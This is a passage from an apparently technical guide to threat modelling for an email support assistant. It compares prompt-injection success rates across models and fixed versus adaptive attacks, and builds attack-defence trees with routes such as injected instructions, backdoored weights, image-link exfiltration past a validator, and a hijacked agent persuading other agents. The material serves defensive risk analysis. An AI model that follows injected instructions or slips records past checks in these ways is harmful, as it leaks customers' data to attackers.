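With p = 2% and k = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The interval for p, from 0.7% to 4.3%, gives a range of about 30% to 89%. The test of 300 emails had no successful attacks, but its upper bound of 1% still allows a 39% chance of at least one success in 50 tries.

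Real attack attempts are rarely independent. The next table compares the formula with measured results for three models. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model and test | Success in one try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
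| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The formula overestimates all three because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one-fifth of situations and never in the rest, the average success rate is 2%. But at least one of 50 tries would succeed in only about 20% of situations, because repeated tries don't help in the others.

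Dependence between tries can also increase the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the fiftieth try than on the first. The attacker may also learn by attacking other systems. Andy Zou of Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models. An attacker could therefore develop an email against another product and send it to the support assistant only once, so a limit on emails per sender would not limit the attacker's tries.

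Attacks on different customers are also related, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes. If 500 attacks a year all used the same wording, a company that expected 10 successes a year from a 2% success rate might see none in most years and several hundred in one.

Similar test cases also make an interval too narrow. No attack succeeded in 720 attempts against Claude Code's auto mode, which would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But if the ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the upper bound would be about 4%. Neither bound covers kinds of attack the testers didn't try, such as the one Rehberger found.

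### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defence by running a published list of attacks against it. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of the 12 defences they tested. Their automated attackers generated attempts, scored the results and used the scores to produce better attempts. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

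Two of the defences change only the prompt, by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request. Attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a fixed test, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% on the fixed test to 96% with the adaptive attack. The adaptive attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, a detector that looks for suspicious text, and more often against the other three detectors. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and compares the tool calls. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke every case.

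These percentages aren't estimates of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, because the researchers assumed an attacker with large computing resources who, when attacking the detectors, could also see their confidence scores. The support assistant would never reveal those scores. The results still show that a determined attacker can succeed more often than the 1% or 2% measured on a fixed test.

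Later studies also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap differs between studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. With one small open model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. With another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

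*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for each defence, gives another reason to distrust low success rates. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect. The generated attacks worked against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. In a few cases they did worse than the fixed attack, partly because the researchers required every new attack to differ from the original ones. An analyst should therefore run both fixed and generated attacks and use the higher success rate. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others.

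*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an attacker that refined its strategies over hundreds of rounds. The attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from the prompt, across nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary code that checked each response before releasing it. This supports putting checks outside the model, although finding a known secret in a response is easier than recognising a false statement about somebody's bill.

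### Published rates for current models

The most widely used figures come from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which is based on public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and succeeded against every model. The version of the benchmark that Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models.

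Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the tracker's December 2026 results, in which Google's Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, followed closely by Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead gives an average per attack, using automatically generated attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for browser agents with and without auto mode.

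| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards active | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | Not given with the figure | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | Not given with the figure | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, December | 15 | Not given with the figure | 94.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 1 / 10 / 15 | General misuse filters, none specific to injection | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
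| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 1 / 10 / 15 | General misuse filters, none specific to injection | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, September | 15 | Whatever its public service includes | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, September | 1 | Not given with the figure | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios, July | Not given with the figure | None / auto mode | 3.7% / 0% |

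The rows don't form a ranking because Fable 5.1's 0.1% and GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% come from different attacks, and the tracker and the September benchmark may not use the same scenarios. Models that took part in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that didn't take part. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means nobody designed the attacks for the models in the report. Their rates therefore come from a fixed test, and an attacker who adapted to one of these models could succeed more often.

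Even so, the differences are large enough to guide a purchase. A company that replaced Nemotron with one of the Gemini 4 models would probably face far fewer successful injections, whatever the exact rates were in its own system.

### Why a rate does not carry over unchanged

A published attack success rate applies only to the model, test and settings used to measure it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, varied widely between tests. In OpenAI's own indirect tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate was 3.1% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark and 19.03% in coding tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product.

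Changing the test can change the measured success rate even when the model's name stays the same. In July, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

The success rate also depends on which tools the model uses. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called other tools. The last setting is closest to the support assistant, but the attackers there were trying to cause irreversible actions such as destroying data or sending money. It may be easier to get the model to write one false sentence in an email it was going to send anyway.

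Conversation length and model settings can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that 2.7% of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, compared with 24.7% of multi-message attacks. For Amazon's Nova Micro, single-message attacks succeeded more often. The support assistant treats each email as a new conversation, so the single-message rate is the relevant one, but this would change if the company added a chat window. Cisco's researchers also found that switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

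A test in English may miss attacks that work in other languages. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a 2024 exercise in which testers got Meta's Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by asking in languages such as Marathi and Telugu. That was a jailbreak, but a company whose customers write in such languages should also test injections in those languages.

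The model may also change even if the company's own code does not. OpenAI notes that the scores it reports for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The company should stay on one version of the model if the supplier allows it, and repeat the test after every update.

Attackers' incentives are harder to reproduce. A competitor in a public contest tries to break as many scenarios as possible, while a fraudster needs only one email that works, and can then reuse it. The company's testers should therefore spend part of their budget improving their most promising email.

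### Using a range instead of a point

Suppose the company runs 300 fixed attacks and 6 succeed. Its testers then spend a week adapting their attacks, and their best email works one time in five. The analysis should use the whole range from 2% to 20%, because using only the 2% figure would leave out most of what the company has learned.

| Chance per try | Where it comes from | Success within 5 tries | Success within 50 tries |
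|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Lower end of the fixed test | 3% | 30% |
| 4.3% | Upper end of the fixed test | 20% | 89% |
| 20% | Best email from the adaptive test | 67% | Almost 100% |

The formula suits the last row fairly well because resending the same email mostly repeats the same random process. In the other rows, it probably overestimates the figure for 50 tries, since some of those tries would use wordings that never work.

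If the company will accept at most a 1% chance that a targeted customer receives a false account number, the assistant fails in every row. A more precise rate wouldn't change the decision to add a check, such as having the executor refuse any reply containing an account number other than the company's own. The testers should then attack the new version, because the model might write the digits as words. More testing is worthwhile when the limit falls inside the range. If the company would accept a 25% chance within five tries, the decision depends on whether real attackers are as good as its testers.

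The range still leaves out attacks that nobody tried, and these could succeed more often than its highest rate of 20% per try. In the worst case, given by the any-output assumption, the chance of success is 100%.

### Whether such rates mean anything

Some researchers reject these rates as measures of security. Nasr and colleagues say they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They follow a long-standing rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even against somebody who knows its design and has ample computing power. An attacker chooses the input, so a success rate averaged over a tester's inputs has no fixed relation to the rate an attacker will achieve. If one wording works every time, the probability of a breach depends on whether somebody finds it, and a count of failed wordings is little help in estimating that probability. Nasr and colleagues conclude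 that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is robust.

The opposing argument is that companies have to choose between models and decide what to spend on safeguards, whether or not they have a proof. Schneier accepts that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Attackers also have limited time and money, so a tester can measure how much effort an attack takes.

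*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports such a measurement for jailbreaks. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining published techniques. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

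Nasr and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that much of cryptography also relies on limits to an attacker's computing power, but exceeding those limits would take far more than current technology can provide, whereas many attackers can get a day on a cluster of graphics processors. They also say detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the analyst can justify a limit on the attacker's effort. A measured success rate is a reasonable basis for a decision if the report states how much effort the testers were allowed, the testers adapted their attacks to the component, and attackers would gain little from more effort. The rate does not justify removing a hard check, because a better attack can suddenly make the rate obsolete.

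Attackers' potential gains also depend on scale. If a working email cost $14,200 to develop, an attacker would lose money using it to divert a single $100 payment. But if the email fooled one customer in four, the attacker would recover the cost after about 568 emails. The company can reduce the attacker's gains without improving the model, by holding back replies when many incoming emails share the same unusual passage.

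## Combining component models into attack trees and risk estimates

An attack success rate measures how often one step of an attack succeeds, such as getting the model to follow a hostile instruction. An attacker who uses the model to steal a customer's record must also complete several other steps, and some routes to the record don't involve the model. An attack-defence tree combines these steps and routes. It is an attack tree with defences attached to the steps they make harder.

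### Building the tree from the component models

Most of the tree comes from work the analyst has already done.

| Earlier result | Place in the tree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossing | Entry step | An email reaches prompt assembly |
| Permitted flow, or an exception to the policy | Connection between steps | An approver may release a reply to an unregistered address |
| Contract assumption | Step to break | The ticket's reply address comes from the database |
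| Measured attack rate | Value on a leaf | How often the model follows an injected instruction |

A trace from a model checker also fits in, as a ready-made list of joint steps.

The tree below is for the goal "a customer's record reaches an outsider" in the version of the support assistant with a validator. "Any" marks alternatives, "all" marks steps that are all required, and square brackets mark defences.

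```
A customer's record reaches an outsider (any)
|
|-- 1. Hijack the model (all, in this order)
|   |-- Get an instruction to the model (any)
|   |   |-- Put it in an email
|   |   |-- Type it into a database field    [check fields at sign-up]
|   |   `-- Plant a backdoor in the weights  [verify the file's source]
|   |-- The model follows the instruction    [more robust model]
|   `-- Get the record past the validator (any)
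|       |-- Use a tool nobody connected to it     [compare the logs]
|       |-- Write a call that two programs
|       |   read differently                      [single parser]
|       `-- Hide the record in an image link      [plain text only]
|
|-- 2. Redirect an ordinary reply (any)
|   |-- Persuade staff to change the
|   |   customer's address          [confirm with the old address]
|   |-- Take over the customer's mailbox
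|   |-- Supply a "reply to" address that
|   |   the ticket code uses        [automatic test]
|   `-- Persuade the approver to release
|       a reply to another address  [show the exact address]
|
|-- 3. Read a copy in the log       [restrict access]
|
`-- 4. No attacker: a ticket names
       the wrong customer           [mark unclear cases "unknown"]
```

In the basic assistant, the last step of branch 1 disappears, because the executor will send anything to anyone. Branch 2 needs no injection, so a more robust model does nothing to prevent it. Branch 4 isn't an attack, but the company wants to prevent the disclosure whatever its cause.

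A reviewer can check the tree against the system diagram and the component contracts. Every boundary crossing in the diagram and every contract assumption should appear in the tree, or the analyst should have written down why it can't contribute to this goal. The label policy permits no flow from a record to a stranger's address, so any route to a stranger must use an exception or defeat the code that enforces the policy.

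### Scoring attack steps in a hospital assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, assign numerical values to attack trees of this kind. They model a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records, and uses outside services such as translators. They build one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. An earlier companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two ratings.

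Each attack path in the newer study has three parts. Preconditions are what the attacker must achieve first, such as gaining control of the model's input. Execution is the attack itself, such as injecting a prompt. Impact is the harm, and the analyst scores it once, at the root of the tree. A hijacked login can lead to a leaked record or a dangerous prescription, so scoring harm at the login step would count it twice.

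For the preconditions and the execution, Nagaraja and Bahsi borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Version 3.1 calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physical contact 0.20 |
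| AC, attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Must somebody else do something, such as click a link? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The easiest possible attack scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout that attacks stay within one security domain, so the privilege weights are those for such attacks.

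To score a leaf, the analyst finds a published vulnerability that resembles the step and copies its four ratings. A group of alternative steps gets the highest score among them, because the attacker picks the easiest. A group of steps that must all succeed gets the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. A path consisting of preconditions P and an execution step V therefore scores min(E(P), E(V)), where E is the score of each part.

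The study's most detailed example is prompt injection meant to interfere with medical procedures. The attacker has five ways to reach the prompt, and the table shows each one's score before and after applying the defences the study proposes for it.

| Route to the prompt | Before | Defence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived session tokens | 0.71 |
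| Infect a user's computer | 3.89 | Tie each session to a known device | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Limit what each role may do | 1.23 |
| Steal a key to the programming interface | 2.07 | Limit what each key may do | 0.90 |
| Intercept the connection | 2.22 | Stricter certificate checks | 1.62 |

The impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, where 0.56 is the CVSS weight for high harm to data integrity. The total score, out of 10, is the sum of the impact and path scores, rounded up. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four sets of defences, with costs on a scale from 1 (a small configuration change) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

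| Defences | Easiest entry | Execution | Path | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five routes | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard the prompt only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five routes and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

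Hardening only the easiest route achieves little, since the attacker moves to the next easiest. Human approval is the most expensive control, and it doesn't change the total risk once the company has hardened all five routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as a way to avoid paying for both, though they still value approval as a last resort.

Under the minimum rule, a path with two difficult steps is no harder than a path with one. If an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of two independent steps, the chance of completing both is 25%, but the minimum rule gives 50%. The maximum rule underestimates the attacker's chance of success because it ignores the extra chances that come from having several routes.

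### Why each route needs its own score

Another rule in the method can hide an open route. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that a difficult entry leaves the attacker in a weak position, which makes the execution step harder too. They therefore replace the execution step's complexity rating with the rating that most entry routes have, or with "high" if there is a tie.

Their own example of a defence has two entry routes, both of low complexity, and an execution step that needs a low-privilege account. With the standard weights, the execution step scores

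8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

The defender then hardens one route, raising its complexity to high. The ratings are now tied, so the execution step also becomes "high complexity":

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

The execution score has fallen by more than 40%, although an attacker who uses the other route faces the same execution step as before. In the support assistant, a filter on incoming email would produce this reduction even though a customer could still type an instruction into an address field.

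Nagaraja and Bahsi call the tie rule conservative, but a cautious estimate of risk assumes that the attacker's task is easy, so a tie should count as low complexity. Even this change wouldn't fully solve the problem, because if an analyst hardens two routes out of three, the majority is "high" although the third route remains open.

It would be better to score each route separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and then take the highest result:

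E = maxᵢ min(E(pᵢ), E(Vᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the i-th entry route and Vᵢ is the execution step for an attacker who took that route. If the open route is at least as easy as the execution step, the example scores 2.84 both before and after the defence. This formula changes none of the results in the table of four defence sets, so the flaw affects people who reuse the method more than the published scores.

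### What the scores can't distinguish

Of the 15 branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi score across their three trees, 13 get the same total of 7.5. They explain that most attacks on an internet-facing assistant get the same four ratings, and that equal scores don't mean equal risks. They use the scores to compare defences, which is reasonable, but the comparison then depends on how effective the analyst judges each defence to be.

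That credit is often a guess. Marking the untrusted text in a prompt is rated 1 on their cost scale and raises the complexity of an injection from low to high, which cuts the execution score from 3.89 to 2.22. Yet Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat a defence of this kind more than 95% of the time. None of the four factors measures how often a model follows an injected instruction, so two models that do so in 1% and 94% of tests could both score 3.89. An analyst could credit the better model only by rating the attack "high complexity".

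The borrowed ratings are also uncertain. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) lists differences between NIST's ratings and those of CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. For one flaw, CERT/CC rated the attack complexity as high and the privileges required as low, while NIST rated the complexity as low and said no privileges were required. The formula gives the flaw a score of 1.62 with CERT/CC's ratings and 3.89 with NIST's, a difference as large as the benefit of hardening all five routes into the hospital assistant.

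CVSS was also an awkward choice for threat analysis, which estimates how hard an attack is in one particular environment. FIRST, the US nonprofit that owns CVSS, defines the basic ratings as qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users' environments.

### Probabilities and defences that fail together

Probabilities avoid some of these problems. The chance of completing two steps that are both required is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded. Analysts often leave out that condition.

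Suppose the company puts two filters in front of the support assistant, and each misses 10% of malicious emails. If their failures are independent, the pair lets through 10% × 10% = 1%. If they miss exactly the same emails, the pair lets through 10%, and the second filter adds no protection. The individual miss rates don't show how much the failures overlap, but the company can measure this by running both filters on the same attacks. If the first misses 30 of 300 and the second misses 18 of those 30, the pair lets through 18 of 300, or 6%.

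Similar dependence can distort a calculation over many routes. Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, mapped how an attacker could move between devices in a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. They gave each known flaw a probability from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data on real attacks to estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. They multiplied the probabilities along each path and then combined the paths as if they were independent:

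P(target) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − P(pathⱼ))

For one device, an energy manager, the formula combined 13 attack paths into a 0.988 probability of success. But all 13 end with the same flaw in the device, which has a probability of only 0.333. An attacker who can't exploit that flaw fails on every path, so on these inputs the combined probability can't exceed 0.333. The formula gives a higher number because it in effect treats each path as a new chance to exploit the flaw.

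*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same mistake with defences. It measures a defence by K, the probability of a catastrophe without the defence divided by the probability with it. Two defences with K = 2 and K = 5 cut the probability by a factor of 10 only if they act on separate steps. If they overlap, the analyst has to model them together.

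A Bayesian network represents such dependence as a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly affects. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The diagram can't contain loops.

For the two filters, the analyst might add a node for the style of the email, with an arrow to each filter. Suppose one malicious email in ten uses a style that neither filter's developers prepared for. Each filter misses 82% of those emails and 2% of the others. Then

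- each filter misses 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 10% overall;
- both filters miss 0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.8%.

The network also gives the success rate of an attacker who adapts. Someone who discovers the unfamiliar style and uses it every time gets past both filters 0.82² = 67% of the time, which an average over ordinary attacks would not show.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of cyberattack, to estimate how much AI helps the attackers. They rejected detailed attack trees because data on specific networks is scarce and experts would have to estimate too many values. Their networks condition each step on the one before it and on how well the attacker's AI does on a benchmark, B:

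P(success) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

This is exact if, once the previous step has succeeded, earlier steps don't affect the next step's chance of success. Otherwise it leaves out some dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues also distinguish an attacker who can try every alternative from one who can try only one. An attacker who can try every way into the support assistant's prompt has a better chance than the best single route offers, so the maximum rule underestimates that attacker's chance.

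The probabilities come mostly from judgement. For one ransomware scenario, each of nine security experts had to supply 50 estimates, with a discussion between two rounds. One expert put a risk factor with AI at a third of its level without AI, even though the question was how much AI would raise it. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts. When both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, but argues that publishing them is still worthwhile because it lets experts find out exactly where they disagree.

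### Failures that spread between agents

A single attack tree is awkward for a company with many agents, because a failure in one agent can become an entry step for another. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) start with the simplest version of this problem, drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent that relies on its output. If an agent fails a check, their system blocks all the agents that depend on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running.

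The number six follows from the blocking rule and the diagram, so it isn't evidence of how failures spread in practice. The company can still use it to see how much a failure could affect without estimating a probability. But an accurate count depends on a complete list of arrows, and agents that exchange messages may have connections that nobody listed.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model two ways a compromise can spread from one agent to another. The compromised agent can exploit a technical link, such as shared credentials, or it can ask another agent to do something and supply a plausible reason. In the second case, the other agent acts with its own legitimate permissions, and nobody has exploited any flaw. For example, a hijacked support assistant might tell a billing agent that a customer has passed an identity check and needs a statement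 sent to a new address.

Suppose each agent has technical links to c others on average, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. It can also send messages to c′ others, each of which it persuades with probability p. The average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises in turn is then

β = cq + c′p

If β is 1 or less, outbreaks stay small. If it is above 1, a large outbreak becomes possible, and the share S of agents it reaches satisfies S = 1 − e^(−βS). With a technical term of 0.8 and no persuasion term, β is 0.8, so a security team that checked only the technical links would approve the fleet. Adding a persuasion term of 0.4 raises β to 1.2, and a large outbreak then reaches 31% of the agents.

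The result depends on Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that an agent which has been talked into a harmful action can then spread the problem both ways. If it can only pass on the persuasion, the larger of the two terms determines whether there is a large outbreak. That term is 0.8 here, so there is none. They think this assumption is usually right when agents share a workspace, since the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read.

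All their parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for real fleets. They cite an experiment as a hint that p isn't negligible. In it, language models traded on signals shown in colour. When the researchers swapped the colours that marked good and bad news but left the stated probabilities unchanged, about a quarter of the models' decisions became plain errors.

The model is most useful for choosing controls. Isolating credentials lowers the technical term but not the persuasion term. A company can lower the persuasion term by restricting which agents may message each other, marking where each instruction came from, and ensuring that a request from another agent never carries the user's authority. Running the agents on different AI models may help less than expected, because a persuasive message is written for a task and may work on several models.

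### Calibrated and invented inputs

A formula gives an answer whether its inputs are measurements or guesses. The score that Karim and colleagues calculate for a warehouse robot is 2,563,283. It comes from

R = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

where F is how often threats occur, Rᵢ is how reachable the system is, E is how easily an attack works, S is severity, A is how far the harm spreads, and K is the effect of the defences. (For these cases, a further term for poor record-keeping is negligible.) A banking agent scores 966,412. Karim and colleagues say that the scores are in no monetary or physical unit and are meant only for comparison.

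The robot still ranked above the banking agent when the inputs were varied at random, but mainly because the ranking was built into the inputs. The robot scores 2.65 times as high as the banking agent, and the values assumed for severity and spread already differ by a factor of 2.64.

An analyst should therefore record where each input comes from. For the support assistant, suppose tests of the record-stealing attack give the same range as the tests with the false account number.

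| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can get an instruction into the prompt | 100% | The design, since anyone can send an email |
| The model follows it at least once in five tries | 3% to 67% | Tests on this system |
| An approver refuses a dangerous request | 13.6% | Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in a different setting |
| A more robust model cuts the success rate per try | To one-tenth | Guess, based on published comparisons |
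| An attacker who fully controls the model finds a way past the validator | 0.5% | Engineers' guess |
| Staff change a customer's address for an impostor | 0.5% to 3% | Support managers' guess |
| Confirming changes with the old address prevents this | Nine times in ten | Support managers' guess |

The first value will hold until somebody changes the design. The test results apply to attackers about as skilled as the testers. The approver's rate might be quite different for emails than for commands. Each guess needs the name of the person who made it, so that a reviewer knows whom to ask. The validator guess is conditional on the attacker already controlling the model, so the analyst can multiply it by the probability of gaining that control without assuming the two steps are independent.

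### Ranking the defences

Suppose the company has the basic assistant and is choosing which defence to add first. The next table adds up the chances of success for the two main routes, hijacking the model and persuading staff to change an address. The sum is an upper bound on the chance that at least one route succeeds, however they depend on each other. The table leaves out the other routes, such as taking over a mailbox, because they would add roughly the same amount to every row.

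| First defence | With all inputs at their lowest | With all inputs at their highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 70% |
| Validator | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| More robust model | 0.8% | 13% |
| Human approver | 3.5% | 64% |
| Confirm address changes | 3.5% | 68% |

None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the company's risk. However, the validator ranks first whether both inputs are high, both are low, or one is high and the other low. The engineers' guess of 0.5% would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 for the more robust model to rank above the validator. Working out how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision is often more useful than trying to estimate the input more accurately.

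The order of the last two defences isn't settled. If the model often follows injected instructions, the approver prevents more leaks. If it rarely does and impostors often succeed, confirming address changes prevents more. The two are best listed as tied until better figures are available.

The ranking also changes once the validator is in place. Confirming address changes, which had been at or near the bottom, now cuts the highest figure from 3.3% to 0.6%, while a more robust model cuts it only to 3.0%. The choice of second defence is less certain than the choice of the first. If the chance of getting past the validator were 1% instead of 0.5%, the more robust model could be the better choice in a company where impostors rarely succeed. The analyst should recalculate after adding each defence, because each one can change which route is easiest.

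Some conclusions do not depend on probabilities. In the water treatment design, Miranda and colleagues found that fixing the flaw in the outer firewall left no path from outside networks to the equipment that controls the plant. They also found that one wrong setting in the inner firewall let an attacker who had reached the zone between the firewalls continue inward. These results depend on which paths exist in the model, so changing the EPSS figures would not affect them. Removing a path is also the safest kind of improvement to the support assistant, provided the tree is complete.

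A ranking can help decide what to build first and where better measurements would matter, but it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Judging that requires comparing an absolute number with a limit. If the company will accept at most a 1% chance that a determined attacker obtains a record, the 0.6% left after the first two defences seems to meet the limit. But that figure depends on three guesses and leaves out several branches of the tree, including the mailbox and the log.

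## Testing the threat model and keeping it current

A branch missing from an attack tree adds nothing to the total, so a low total may only mean that the analyst overlooked something. The company therefore has to test the threat model as well as the assistant.

### Boundaries and assumptions

For every boundary crossing in the system diagram, a reviewer should be able to find the code or setting that enforces the boundary, switch it off in a test copy, and see a test fail. For example, removing the validator's check on recipients should make the test with the stranger's injected email fail, because the record now goes out. If every test still passes, either no test exercises the check or the check does nothing.

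Some boundaries are enforced only by a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to ignore orders in emails. For each of these, the analyst should record the measured rate at which it holds, with the date and model version.

Assumptions need a different test, in which the analyst supposes that each one is false and follows the consequences. If the support assistant's filter misses an image link, the plain-text rule still prevents the image from loading, although a customer might click the address. If somebody adds a tool that bypasses the validator, nothing else stops the leak. Testers should start with the assumptions whose failure alone would release a record. Someone other than the threat model's author should do the testing, because the author has already decided that the assumptions are reasonable.

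### Replaying EchoLeak

Real incidents test a threat model against events that its author didn't choose. The analyst lists the flows in the incident and compares them with the version of the model that existed before the incident became public. For each flow, the analyst checks whether the diagram contains it, whether it crosses a marked boundary, and whether the mechanism named in the model would have stopped it. If the incident happened to another company's product, the analyst first draws a diagram of that product from what was public at the time. Any leak looks obvious afterwards, so a colleague who hasn't read about the incident should draw the diagram.

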